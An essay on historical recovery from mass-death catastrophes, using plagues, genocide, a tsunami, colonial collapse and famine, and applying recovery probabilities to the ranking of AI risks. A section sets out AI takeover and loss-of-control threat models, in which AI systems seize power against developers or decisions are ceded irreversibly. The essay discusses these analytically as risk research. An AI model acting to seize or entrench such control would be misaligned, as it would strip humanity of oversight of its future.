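# How fast societies recover from catastrophes, and what this means for ranking AI risks

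## What counts as recovery, and which outcomes are compared

Plague, war and famine have at times killed a third or more of a society's people within a few years. Many of these societies regained their population and wealth, but some never did. That record matters for judging disasters larger than any in history, including those that artificial intelligence might cause. If the survivors of a global catastrophe would almost certainly rebuild, killing nearly everyone does far less damage to the long-run future than killing everyone, but if they would never rebuild, the damage is about the same.

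The standard version of this comparison in moral philosophy comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which considers three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few would dispute that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which of the two differences is larger. He thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he held that the gap between that war and extinction is "very much greater".

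Parfit's reason was that extinction would prevent almost all of civilization's possible history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, the five thousand years so far would take up less than half a second. Parfit expected two groups with little else in common to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count the happiness that would never exist. People who care less about that sum than about science, art and moral progress would say that the highest achievements in all three still lie ahead.

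Both groups need the survivors' descendants to rebuild civilization. One percent of today's 8 billion people is 80 million, roughly the population of Germany, and they would be spread across a badly damaged planet. If they and their descendants never got beyond subsistence farming, the 99% war would already have destroyed most of what Parfit feared losing in extinction. He did not argue in that passage that they would rebuild.

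In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) describe Parfit as holding that extinction is uniquely bad because people could recover from anything less. They also tested his guess about what most people think, replacing his 99% deaths with 80%. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Of those asked, only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the American ones chose the second. In other groups, who also read a text about long-term consequences, the shares were 50% and 39%. They were 77% and 67% when the text described a very long future that was better than today's world in every way.

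But those extra texts both drew attention to the long run and told people that humanity could recover. A participant who read the plain version and chose the gap between no catastrophe and 80% deaths may have cared mostly about the deaths, or may have doubted that the world would ever recover from losing four fifths of its people. So we can't tell from the experiment whether a disagreement was about ethics or about recovery.

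### What can recover

"Recovery" can refer to population, total output (what the whole economy produces in a year) or output per person, and a society can regain some of these without the others. Total output and output per person can even move in opposite directions. Suppose an epidemic kills 40% of a country's 10 million people but leaves the fields, tools and buildings intact. If annual output falls from 100 units to 75, the economy has shrunk by a quarter, but output per million people has risen by a quarter, from 10 units to 12.5. A historian who tracks wages might therefore report a boom, while one who tracks tax receipts might report a slump.

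Skills and institutions are harder to count. They consist of trained people and the schools, courts and administrations that train and organize them. Industrial technology is the ability to make modern goods such as steel, fertilizer and electric power. A population can grow back to its old size on subsistence farming without regaining that ability. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists a case of this kind among the outcomes that worry analysts of extreme risk. In that case, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population at subsistence, and advanced technological civilization never re-emerges.

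Two further outcomes, long-run prospects and control over the future, don't appear in historical statistics. Long-run prospects are a civilization's chances of a good future over the following centuries and millennia. A society might rebuild all its factories and still have worse prospects than before. Control over the future is people's ability to steer where their civilization goes, and they could lose it even if every factory kept running.

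The recovery of anything countable can also be measured in two ways. Level recovery is the return of population or output to its size before the catastrophe. Trend recovery is its return to where it would have been without the catastrophe. For example, a plague might kill 30% of a population of 10 million that had been growing by 0.5% a year. If the population then grows at 1% a year, it reaches level recovery, at 10 million, after about 36 years. Without the plague, it would by then have been 12 million. Trend recovery takes about 72 years, by which time the population is about 14 million. If growth instead stays at 0.5%, level recovery takes about 72 years, and the population stays 30% below its old trend for as long as those growth rates hold. A report that a country "recovered within decades" can therefore be true of level recovery but not of trend recovery.

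Economists often build recovery into their models. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, uses a standard one. It adds up people's wellbeing over time, giving less weight to wellbeing further in the future, and multiplies each moment by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. In an ordinary disaster, consumption drops and then rebounds, whereas extinction removes all later wellbeing from the sum. Leigh accepts that a catastrophe short of extinction belongs in the same class if it permanently rules out recovery.

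### The AI outcomes

Philosophers call that wider class existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by a permanent bad outcome with survivors. Greaves gives the examples of a collapse that nobody ever reverses and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world forever. Three outcomes involving AI need separate treatment, and only some of them are existential catastrophes.

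The first outcome is extinction, in which no human remains alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. People live all over the globe, and some depend on infrastructure much less than others. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the last survivors, as well as what would bring down institutions.

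A non-extinction AI catastrophe is a disaster, caused or enabled by AI, that kills very many people but leaves survivors who still govern themselves. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with an AI model's help would qualify. The AI need not be powerful or have aims of its own, since people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. This is the AI outcome most like past plagues and wars, so the historical evidence applies to it most directly.

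Permanent loss of control is a state in which people can no longer steer the future and cannot regain the ability, whether or not they survive. Published definitions of loss of control are mostly looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on the distinction between costly and impossible. This distinction matters for recovery because people might still regain control even if doing so meant terrible losses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which could include cases where a path exists but nobody can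 see it yet.

People could also mistake a permanent loss for a temporary one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and secures itself with powerful AI. Only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever overthrow it. Everyone else organizes resistance and rationally hopes to be rescued within their lifetimes. This is lock-in, in which rulers, values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, and the people living under it have no evidence of it. Greaves's example has human rulers, but people ruled by AI would face the same uncertainty. Optimism or despair in the first years would not show whether the loss was permanent.

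People can lose control suddenly or slowly. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. The slow route involves no seizure. Governments and companies hand over one decision after another, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody can take the decisions back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that control comes in degrees, and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others find them likely enough to deserve attention given the stakes.

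Mass death and loss of control can each occur without the other. An AI takeover might kill billions, or it might kill almost nobody because the AI systems had no need to. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people who remain numerous, healthy and prosperous but have permanently lost all influence over civilization's direction. They contrast this with a catastrophe that has extraordinarily high mortality but leaves survivors who can still recover. Their total probability of existential outcomes includes a separate term for those that occur without a civilization-scale disaster. They warn against dropping this term unless one is willing to assume it is zero.

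*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarizes a scheme that makes a similar separation. The scheme grades loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. It calls severe harm "bounded" loss of control if people can still stop it, and "strict" if it persists. It has no label for harm that is mild and permanent, so the case of the prosperous but powerless population counts as "strict" only if losing all say over the future is severe in itself.

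### The relative long-run loss

Two quantities let us compare these outcomes with extinction. The recovery probability, R, is the chance that a civilization with modern technology returns after a given catastrophe. The second-attempt ratio, s, is the recovered civilization's chance of a good long-run future, divided by the chance the original civilization had before the catastrophe.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity now has a 50% chance of a good long-run future. A catastrophe strikes, the survivors' descendants have a 90% chance of rebuilding, and a rebuilt civilization would have a 40% chance of a good future. Then R is 0.9 and s is 0.8 (40 divided by 50). The overall chance of a good future is now 36%, which is 0.9 times 40%. The catastrophe has cost 14 percentage points, where extinction would have cost all 50, so its long-run cost is 28% of the cost of extinction. The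 starting figure of 50% cancels out, and the general formula is:

**Relative long-run loss = 1 − R × s**

Parfit's comparison looks less secure in these terms. If we leave aside the deaths themselves and set the long-run cost of extinction at 1, the gap between peace and the 99% war is 1 − R × s, and the gap between that war and extinction is R × s. The two gaps are equal when R × s is 0.5. When it is 0.9, the second gap is nine times as large as the first, which fits his "very much greater". When it is 0.6, the second gap is only one and a half times as large. His conclusion therefore holds only if survivors are very likely to rebuild and the rebuilt civilization has nearly the prospects of the old one.

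The formula also helps determine whether a catastrophe with survivors is bad enough to be existential. Greaves would count an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. She offers 90% as one possible threshold and calls 50% reasonable as well. A loss of 28% is below both. If R were 0.5 instead of 0.9, with s unchanged, the loss would be 60%, and the collapse would be existential under the 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

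Permanent loss of control does not fit the formula well. Modern technology might never disappear, in which case R is close to 1 and s has to account for the whole loss. The result also cannot exceed 1, because neither R nor s can be negative, so the formula cannot represent a future worse than extinction, such as one in which most people live in misery under rulers they can never remove.

It also assumes that value lies mostly in the long-run future, and it leaves out both the deaths in the catastrophe and the hardship of the centuries of rebuilding. People who care mainly about those alive now reject this assumption. For them, a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone.

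The formula also assumes that nothing of value follows extinction. Greaves doubts that this must hold. If another species or an AI replaced humans, and had the intelligence and capacity for wellbeing that make humans matter, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even AI that felt nothing might create beings that lived well. Extinction would then be less bad than the formula assumes, and catastrophes with survivors would be worse by comparison. Some people think human extinction would be no loss, because of the harm humans do to other animals, so they can't measure other catastrophes against the loss from extinction.

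The formula also assigns no value to survivors who never regain modern technology. A farming population of a hundred million that lasted a billion years would surely have some value. That value would be negligible compared with that of a civilization that spreads to other stars, but considerable compared with that of one that never leaves the Earth.

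## How populations grow back after mass deaths

How long a population takes to regain its old size depends on the share of people who died, d, and the yearly rate at which the survivors' numbers grow, g. A population of N people falls to (1 − d) × N. If it then grows steadily at rate g, after t years it numbers (1 − d) × N × e^(gt), where e is the base of natural logarithms. Level recovery comes when that figure equals N again. Dividing both sides by (1 − d) × N and taking logarithms gives the recovery time:

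**t = ln(1/(1 − d)) / g**

| Share of people killed | Growth of 0.25% a year | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 204 years | 51 years | 26 years |
| 90% | 921 years | 230 years | 115 years |
| 99.9% | 2,763 years | 691 years | 345 years |

Europe lost about 40% of its people to the Black Death, the plague of 1347 to 1352. If 99.9% of the world's 8 billion people died today, about 8 million would be left.

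Recovery time depends heavily on the growth rate, g, and less on the share of people killed. A catastrophe that kills 99.9% of a population leaves a hundredth as many survivors as one that kills 90%, but at the same growth rate, recovery takes only three times as long. After equal losses, a population growing by 0.25% a year takes eight times as long to recover as one growing by 2%. If deaths continue to outnumber births, the population never recovers, however few people the catastrophe killed. For trend recovery, g must be the amount by which growth exceeds its old rate.

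Growth rates are easier to judge as family sizes. Demographers measure family size with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. If nearly all children survive and there is no migration, a rate of about 2.1, called replacement level, keeps a population steady. With generations 30 years apart, annual growth of 0.25% requires about 2.3 children per woman, 1% requires 2.8 and 2% requires 3.8.

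According to an argument that goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, population growth should speed up after a disaster. Deaths leave each survivor with more land and make workers scarcer. Young people can then afford a household sooner, so they marry earlier and have more children, and better-fed children are more likely to survive. As the population rises, land gets scarce again and growth slows. The argument works best where most people farm and the disaster leaves the fields usable.

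### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death met both conditions. It left buildings and tools intact, and it killed young and old, rich and poor at broadly similar rates. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) estimate in *Pandemics and Cities* that Europe regained its pre-plague population in about 1600. Recovering from a 40% loss over 250 years means average growth of 0.2% a year, which is below the lowest rate in the table. England, France, Italy and Spain lost more than the average, between 50% and 60% of their people. England regained its pre-plague population around 1600 at the earliest, although at 1% annual growth it would have needed less than a century.

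After the Black Death, the population grew slowly even though survivors had more land per head and eventually higher wages. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) found that the wage gains lasted only in parts of Europe.

One reason populations recovered slowly after the Black Death is that the plague kept coming back for two centuries, usually in a few cities at a time and with far fewer deaths than in the first wave. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth have modeled another possible reason. In their model, better-paid survivors buy more goods made in cities, so more people move there to make them. Because medieval cities were unhealthy, this migration raises the death rate and holds the population down. In both cases, later deaths offset part of any rise in births among survivors. A catastrophe whose cause keeps circulating, as an engineered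 pathogen might, could have the same effect.

Jedwab and colleagues also matched estimates of plague deaths with population figures for 165 individual cities, which held about 60% of Western Europe's urban population in 1300. Venice lost 60% of its people and Milan 15%, and across the sample a city's losses had almost no relation to its size or its access to trade. Timing mattered more. The plague entered Europe through the Sicilian port of Messina and grew less deadly as it spread, so the cities it reached early suffered most. When it reached a city depended largely on chance, so the researchers could treat the differences in mortality as close to an experiment.

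In cities where plague mortality was 10 percentage points higher, population growth between 1300 and 1400 was 8.7 points lower, which means they barely recovered in the first fifty years. The gap had shrunk to 2.8 points by 1500 and disappeared by 1600. On average, cities regained their pre-plague populations within two centuries.

Some cities differed sharply from the average, either never recovering or ending up larger than before. Those that recovered tended to have good farmland, a coast or a river, or a place on old roads and trade routes. Cities without such advantages could collapse permanently, because people could now choose to live elsewhere.

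Hard-hit areas recovered partly through migration. Labor was scarce there, so people moved in from lightly hit areas, which as a result had more deserted villages. Migration can bring about real recovery in a single city, but across a continent it only moves the survivors around. After a catastrophe that struck every region, there might also be no lightly hit area with people to spare. The 250 years Europe took to recover is therefore a better guide to a global catastrophe than the two centuries its cities took.

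### Downturns in the archaeological record

The Black Death is a single case, and historians know it well partly because enough clerks survived to keep records. For societies without writing, archaeologists have to infer population from what people left behind. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to do this for 16 regions over 30,000 years. More people leave more datable remains, so the number of dates from a period should rise and fall with population. The researchers fitted a curve of steady growth to each region's dates. They counted a downturn from when the number of dates fell significantly below the range the curve predicted until it returned to that range.

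The study found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. In about a third of them, activity fell by more than half. By the end of the downturn, activity had returned to at least 90% of its starting level in 40% of cases, but was still below the starting level in 86%. Often the next downturn began before activity had fully recovered. Full recovery within a century or so was therefore uncommon, though partial recovery was common.

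We can probably learn little from these numbers about how fast survivors can multiply once the danger has passed. Most of the downturns were not sudden. Aridity was the most common environmental cause, and a century-long drought can keep a population low the whole time, whereas the survivors of a plague may start having children the next year. Nobody has identified a clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns. A fall in the number of dates can also mean that people moved away or changed how they lived. The researchers left out downturns of ten years or less and chose only regions where earlier studies had reported a downturn, so the sample does not represent all of prehistory.

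The main finding of Riris and colleagues was that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more fully. They suggest this is because survivors passed on what they had learned. But the way they measured frequency may explain part of the result. For each downturn, they divided the running count of the region's downturns by the length of that downturn. Shorter downturns therefore score as more frequent, and they also have less time to become deep.

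### Births after mass deaths

Birth records from recent disasters show in much more detail how survivors responded. The largest modern case is Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from April 1975 to January 1979 and killed people by execution, forced labor and starvation. In *The boundaries of genocide*, Heuveline (2015) reconstructed the population from censuses and other records while varying the uncertain inputs. His median estimate was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21% of the population, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 2.8 million.

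Heuveline and Poch found in *The impact of violence on fertility* (2005) that fertility in Cambodia fell by a third under the Khmer Rouge. Marriages then surged for two years, and for a decade after that, married couples had children at a higher rate than before the regime. In a fuller 2007 study, which used birth histories that women gave in 2000, they found that fertility nearly doubled between 1978 and 1980 and passed its pre-war level.

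De Walque (2004), in *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia*, used a national survey of 15,557 women to trace the marriages behind the country's rebound in births. Women born in 1955–59 would normally have married about five years before those born in 1960–64, but first marriages in both groups peaked in 1979. In the early 1980s, women born in the 1950s had a more than 30% chance of giving birth in any given year.

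Far more adult men than women died, but most of the surviving women still found partners. By 2000, no more than 5% of the women born between 1950 and 1964 had never married. Women who reached marriageable age just after the regime's fall married men closer to their own age than usual, and more of them married younger men. Losing men harms a population's growth less than losing women does, as long as the survivors can adjust whom they marry in this way.

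Some of the boom consisted of marriages and births that people had put off. That explains the burst of 1979 and 1980 well, but less easily explains ten years of higher marital fertility. Heuveline and Poch took the boom as evidence that mortality can itself raise fertility. At 2% growth, a population that has lost 21% returns to its old size in about 12 years, so a ten-year boom could make up most of the loss.

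War and starvation lasted for years in Cambodia, so postponed births and extra births are hard to tell apart. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004 allows a cleaner test. It killed about 170,000 people in two Indonesian provinces, nearly all within a few hours, and nobody had delayed having children in anticipation of it. Where the water went depended on the shape of the coast, so neighboring communities could have very different losses.

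*The Effects of Mortality on Fertility* (Nobles, Frankenberg and Thomas, 2014) uses a survey from ten months before the tsunami and five yearly rounds of interviews afterwards. It compares 92 communities where the tsunami killed people, 29% of residents on average, with 191 communities in the same districts where it killed almost nobody. The paper leaves out births in 2005 because couples had conceived many of those children before the disaster.

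| Total fertility rate | 2000–2004 | 2006–2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities with tsunami deaths | 2.18 | 2.67 | +0.49 |
| Communities without tsunami deaths | 2.74 | 2.52 | −0.22 |

Relative to their neighbors, women in the stricken communities went from having fewer children to having more, a swing of 0.71 children per woman.

Nobles and colleagues attributed 87% of the extra births to women who had no children before the tsunami, and only 13% to mothers who had lost children. The bereaved mothers averaged about a tenth of an additional birth each, far from enough to make up their losses. Among the women who had been childless, the chance of giving birth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional percentage point of their community's people who died, compared with mothers whose children had all survived. The researchers think many people wanted to help rebuild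 their communities. Remarriage also contributed, because more men than women survived and some widowers married younger women.

Whether the population grew back depends on whether women had more children in total or had the same number earlier, which the first five years were too short to show. If fertility stayed at 2.67 children per woman and nobody moved in or out, growth would settle at about 0.8% a year, and the population would take about 43 years to recover from a 29% loss. If women only had children earlier, fertility would later drop below its old level and much of the gain would disappear. Growth would also start more slowly than the fertility rate suggests, because the tsunami killed about a third of the women of childbearing age in these communities, compared with 19% of prime-age men.

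Births rebound less regularly after mass deaths than Cambodia and Aceh, the worst-hit Indonesian province, suggest. *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic Research on Climate-Related Threats* reports that fertility commonly falls in wars and rises afterwards, and that it tends to rise after earthquakes and hurricanes. But this review also cites another, which concluded that the evidence was still too limited for general rules. In Rwanda, women who lived in the areas worst hit by the 1994 genocide married later and had their first child later than other women, according to PRB, a population research organization.

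*Human fertility after a disaster*, the broadest systematic review, is even less encouraging. Of the 108 effects whose direction was known, 77 were falls in fertility and 26 were rises. Among the 46 estimates that allowed for existing trends, 59% were falls, which is statistically compatible with an even split. Falls predominated after disease outbreaks but not after physical disasters such as earthquakes, which matters if the catastrophe is a pandemic. However, few studies isolate the effect of losing a large share of the population, and a community that has lost 1 person in 1,000 has little reason to rebuild its numbers.

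### Rebounding from low fertility

Women in prehistoric and medieval societies had to bear many children to keep the population steady, and even in the parts of Aceh that the tsunami struck, fertility had been slightly above replacement before the disaster. Many populations today would start a recovery from much lower fertility. The total fertility rate is 1.26 in Japan, 1.32 in Thailand and 1.04 in Singapore, according to *Aging in Southeast Asia and Japan*, which uses World Bank data from December 2024. Fertility is below replacement in five of Southeast Asia's eleven countries and in more than half of the countries in the world.

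At Japan's fertility rate, each generation is 40% smaller than the one before. In the long run, the country would lose 40% of its people every 30 years or so, the same share that the Black Death killed, even without a catastrophe. That is a growth rate of about −1.7% a year, so the formula gives no recovery time. A plague that killed 40% of such a population would only bring forward a decline that was already under way.

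Even a response as large as Aceh's would not reverse this. Adding 0.71 children per woman brings Thailand to 2.03, Japan to 1.97 and Singapore to 1.75, all still below 2.1. These countries probably would not respond as strongly, either. *Fertility and contraception among women of reproductive age following a disaster* reports that after Japan's 2011 earthquake, births in the stricken area were lower than expected in five of the seven months that researchers checked. In the 14 American counties that Hurricane Katrina hit hardest in 2005, births fell by 19% over the following year. However, that figure covers only people who still lived there, so it includes the effect of families leaving. Both disasters also killed far less than 29% of the population.

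A far larger catastrophe might raise fertility more. In Aceh, births rose more after the tsunami where a larger share of neighbors had died, and a loss of 29% is small compared with 90%. People in low-fertility countries also want to replace children they lose. After the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China, thousands of parents had lost their only child, and a state program helped some of the women have another. The best precedent may be Western Europe after World War II. Fertility there had been near or below replacement in the 1930s, and Nobles and colleagues note that births rose much more after the war than they did after the tsunami. But neutral Sweden and Switzerland also had baby booms, so a response to wartime deaths can't be the whole explanation.

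A catastrophe could also raise fertility by removing what keeps it low. Survivors who had lost contraception, pensions and city jobs might need children to work the land and support them in old age. I think this is likely enough that today's birth rates in Tokyo or Singapore are weak evidence of how many children their survivors would have as farmers. But survivors would also lose modern medicine. De Walque found that 22% of Cambodian children born between 1975 and 1979 died before their fifth birthday. With child mortality that high, women would need to have about 2.7 births each to keep the population steady, and close to 3.7 for it to grow by 1% a year.

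Low fertility is therefore a greater obstacle to regrowth after a catastrophe that leaves modern life largely intact, because the survivors would still have their reasons for having small families. They would also still have their technology, so the recovery probability, R, could be close to 1 even if the population never regained its old size.

Averages also hide groups with larger families. In Thailand, for example, fertility has fallen less in the south, where more Muslims live. Suppose that 95% of a catastrophe's survivors belong to groups that shrink by 1.7% a year and 5% to groups that grow by 1%, and that children have families the size of their parents'. The total population falls for about 130 years, to 29% of the number who survived, and then rises because the growing groups have come to outnumber the shrinking ones. After a catastrophe that killed 90%, the population would regain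 its old size in about 530 years, compared with 230 in the table. This assumes that the growing groups keep having larger families throughout. If they grew by only 0.5% a year, recovery would take more than a thousand years.

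## Populations and societies that did not recover

A population that grows by 1% a year but loses 30% of its people every 25 years never recovers, because each round leaves it about 10% smaller. The Indigenous peoples of the Americas went through something like this after 1492, and theirs is the largest known failure to recover. Populations have also failed to recover for reasons other than repeated disasters. Ireland's kept falling for decades after the famine of the 1840s because people emigrated, and the cities of western Europe shrank after the Roman Empire as they lost the trade and government that had supported them.

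### Epidemics and conquest in the Americas

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived, so scholars estimate the population from tribute lists, army sizes, ruins and later colonial censuses. *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (Newson 1993) lists twentieth-century estimates ranging from 8.4 million to 112.5 million. About 6 million people were left in 1600, so these estimates imply a loss of between 29% and 95%. According to Newson, most researchers now reject the lowest figures and few accept the highest.

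Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published regional estimates in every possible way. They estimated that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that the population had fallen by 90% by 1600. The middle half of the combinations put the 1492 population between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They weighted every estimate equally regardless of quality, so this range would not reflect any error that most of the estimates share.

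Several epidemics together could have killed 90%, even if none did so alone. Europeans and enslaved Africans brought at least eight major diseases, whereas the Black Death was a single disease. People who survived smallpox had no protection against measles. If each of the eight diseases killed 30% of those still alive, together they would kill 94%.

Births rose after mass deaths in Cambodia and Aceh, but Newson gives several reasons why they often did not in the Americas. The new diseases killed adults as well as children, including many women of childbearing age. Survivors lost years looking for new partners, and in a small community custom might rule out the few who were left. Colonial documents also describe more abstinence, abortion and infanticide.

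Small, isolated communities were also vulnerable to repeated epidemics. Measles needs a population of roughly 200,000 to 500,000 to keep circulating, and where it does, most people catch it in childhood and are immune as adults. In a small, isolated community it dies out, a generation grows up without immunity, and the next outbreak kills adults again. A catastrophe that splits a large population into such communities could therefore leave the survivors more vulnerable to later epidemics.

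Disease does not fully explain the population collapse in Spanish America. Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, points out that the Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox reached them in 1518. Other infections may have contributed, since Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak on Hispaniola to 1497. Livi-Bacci blames civil wars for most of Peru's population decline during the first two decades of Spanish rule.

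Conquest also made the epidemics worse. Spanish officials moved scattered families into larger towns, where infections spread more easily. Forced labor brought workers from many villages together, and some carried diseases home.

The Guaraní of Paraguay also suffered repeated epidemics, but their numbers in the Jesuit missions grew by about 1.4% a year, from 40,000 in the early 1640s to more than 140,000 in the early 1730s. *Misiones paraquariae*, a study of the missions' demography, attributes this growth to a long peace and to the Jesuits' insistence on early, monogamous marriage, which kept births high enough to make up for deaths in bad years. After the Jesuits were expelled in 1767–68, the mission population declined and scattered. The Guaraní had not governed themselves in the missions, so security and stable households may matter more for regrowth than independence does.

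Control over their own livelihoods seems to have affected whether communities in Mexico recovered. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) followed 1,093 settlements from a Spanish survey of 1548 to about 1790. Their average population fell from an estimated 2,377 to 128 by 1646, a loss of 95%. By 1790, 36% of the settlements had disappeared, but 13% were larger than at the start.

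Settlements that made cochineal, a red dye from a domesticated insect, did unusually well. Europeans prized the dye but could not raise the insects overseas, and the work took too much skill and care for forced labor on plantations. The producers' yearly risk of disappearing was a fifth that of similar settlements, and by 1790 they had 1.7 times as many people. Demand for quetzal feathers collapsed after the conquest, and settlements that had supplied them ended up more than 86% smaller than similar ones. Some settlements that vanished from the records may have merged with neighbors rather than died out, but the comparison still suggests that survivors did better when the conquerors needed their product and could not seize the means of making it.

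Indigenous populations in Spanish America began to recover late and grew slowly. In three Mexican bishoprics, the Indigenous population grew by 20% in the second half of the seventeenth century, or less than 0.4% a year. In Peru, growth did not begin until the second half of the eighteenth century. By the end of Spanish rule, every Indigenous group that had met Europeans was less than half its former size, according to Newson's *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America*.

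Mexico as a whole did not regain its 1519 population until 1940, according to Country Studies' *Population*, which draws on a Library of Congress handbook. That date assumes 20 million people in 1519. If there were only 10 million, Mexico passed its old level before 1910, when it had 15 million. Either way, the later figures include the descendants of Europeans and Africans, so they do not measure how far the peoples who lived there in 1519 recovered.

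### Emigration from Ireland

Ireland had 8.2 million people in 1841. Potato blight struck in 1845 and returned in later years. About a million people died, more than a million emigrated, and by 1851 the population was 6.6 million. At 1% annual growth it would have recovered in about 22 years. Instead it kept falling, to 4.4 million by 1911.

Ireland's population has still not recovered. The Republic of Ireland had 5,525,600 people in April 2026, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Population and Migration Infographic April 2026* (2026). Northern Ireland had 1,927,900 in mid-2024, according to *Population in Northern Ireland continues to grow* (2025), from its statistics agency, NISRA. The combined population of about 7.45 million is 9% below the 1841 level, 185 years later. Great Britain's population more than tripled over the same period, so Ireland is much further from trend recovery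 than from level recovery.

Irish births outnumbered deaths for most of that time, but the surplus left for Britain and America, where wages were higher. The deaths and departures freed up land. By Malthus's argument, this should have let young people marry earlier, but many families used the land to build larger farms and passed each farm to a single child. The other children often had to emigrate or stay unmarried. Extra land per survivor therefore does not guarantee a rebound, because the survivors may not use it to start new households.

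Immigration may now return the island's population to its 1841 level, after emigration kept it from recovering. In the year to April 2026, the Republic gained 48,100 people from net immigration and nearly 19,000 from births exceeding deaths (Central Statistics Office, 2026). If both continued at that rate and Northern Ireland's population stayed level, the island would pass its 1841 total in about 11 years. Without net immigration, it would take about 38. Northern Ireland is unlikely to add much, since NISRA's *Northern Ireland population projected to peak at 1.94 million in 2031* (2026) projects a decline after 2031.

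The Irish who left had children elsewhere, so Ireland is a poor guide to what would follow a catastrophe that left survivors nowhere better to go. It is still a good warning about how a single damaged region might fare beside richer neighbors.

### Western Europe after Rome

The city of Rome had about 1 million people in the year 100 and about 50,000 in 800. It did not reach a million again until the twentieth century. *Medieval cities through the lens of urban economics*, by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, describes the wider decline. Around the year 200, about 11% of Europeans lived in towns of more than 2,000 people. The leading database of historical cities lists only 36 such towns in 800. Economic decline, the fall of the Western Roman Empire, a plague in 541–542 and a changing climate all contributed.

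Rome had depended on grain shipped across the Mediterranean, much of it collected as tax. Without an empire to collect and move the grain, the region around the city could not feed a million people, so high birth rates alone could not have restored the city's population. Urban growth resumed around 1000, and long-distance trade spread across Europe from the eleventh century. Cities in the Middle East had not declined when the western empire fell, and until about 1000 they held more people than Europe's. Europe therefore had a neighboring region with working cities while it rebuilt its own, an advantage that no region would have after a global collapse.

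A society can also gain when a city never recovers. Roman towns collapsed in Britain but survived in France. When river trade later became important, many French towns stayed on their Roman sites, but Britain had lost its old towns, so its new ones grew up in better places along navigable water.

The historian Ian Morris has tried to measure the whole decline with an index of social development. The index adds up scores for energy use per person, the size of the largest city, military power and information technology in the most developed part of the West at each date. The score peaked under the early Roman Empire and did not return to that level until about the eighteenth century.

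Critics dispute both Morris's choice of measures and his numbers. Nearly all of the Roman score comes from energy use and city size, and the energy researchers Vaclav Smil and Paolo Malanima have put Roman energy use well below Morris's figure. A lower Roman peak would mean an earlier recovery. The index also measures the most developed part of the "West", which for several centuries was the Islamic Middle East, so it probably understates how far western Europe fell. And a capital's size partly reflects its rulers' power to bring in food from elsewhere. When rulers lost that power, the index would have dropped even if farmers ate as well as before.

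### Collapses that ordinary people survived

In archaeology, a collapse does not have to involve mass death. Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023) cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A society can lose its kings, monuments and tax collectors while most of its people continue farming.

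Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, argues in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that ordinary people were often better off after a collapse. The book covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, according to Carrington's interview with Kemp, *‘Self-termination is most likely’*. Kemp sees many states as systems through which an elite extracts wealth by threatening violence, so the elite loses most when the state falls. One of his modern examples, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book, is Somalia, which he considers better off without its dictatorship even though warlords followed.

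Kemp set out some of the evidence in an earlier essay for Aeon. An Egyptian governor's account from about 2120 BCE describes people so hungry that they ate their children. But the governor had recently taken office and wanted credit for ending a crisis. Graves from the period are also evidence against his account, because non-elite tombs became richer and more common. In Sumer, in ancient Mesopotamia, the fall of the state freed many farmers from heavy taxes and forced labor.

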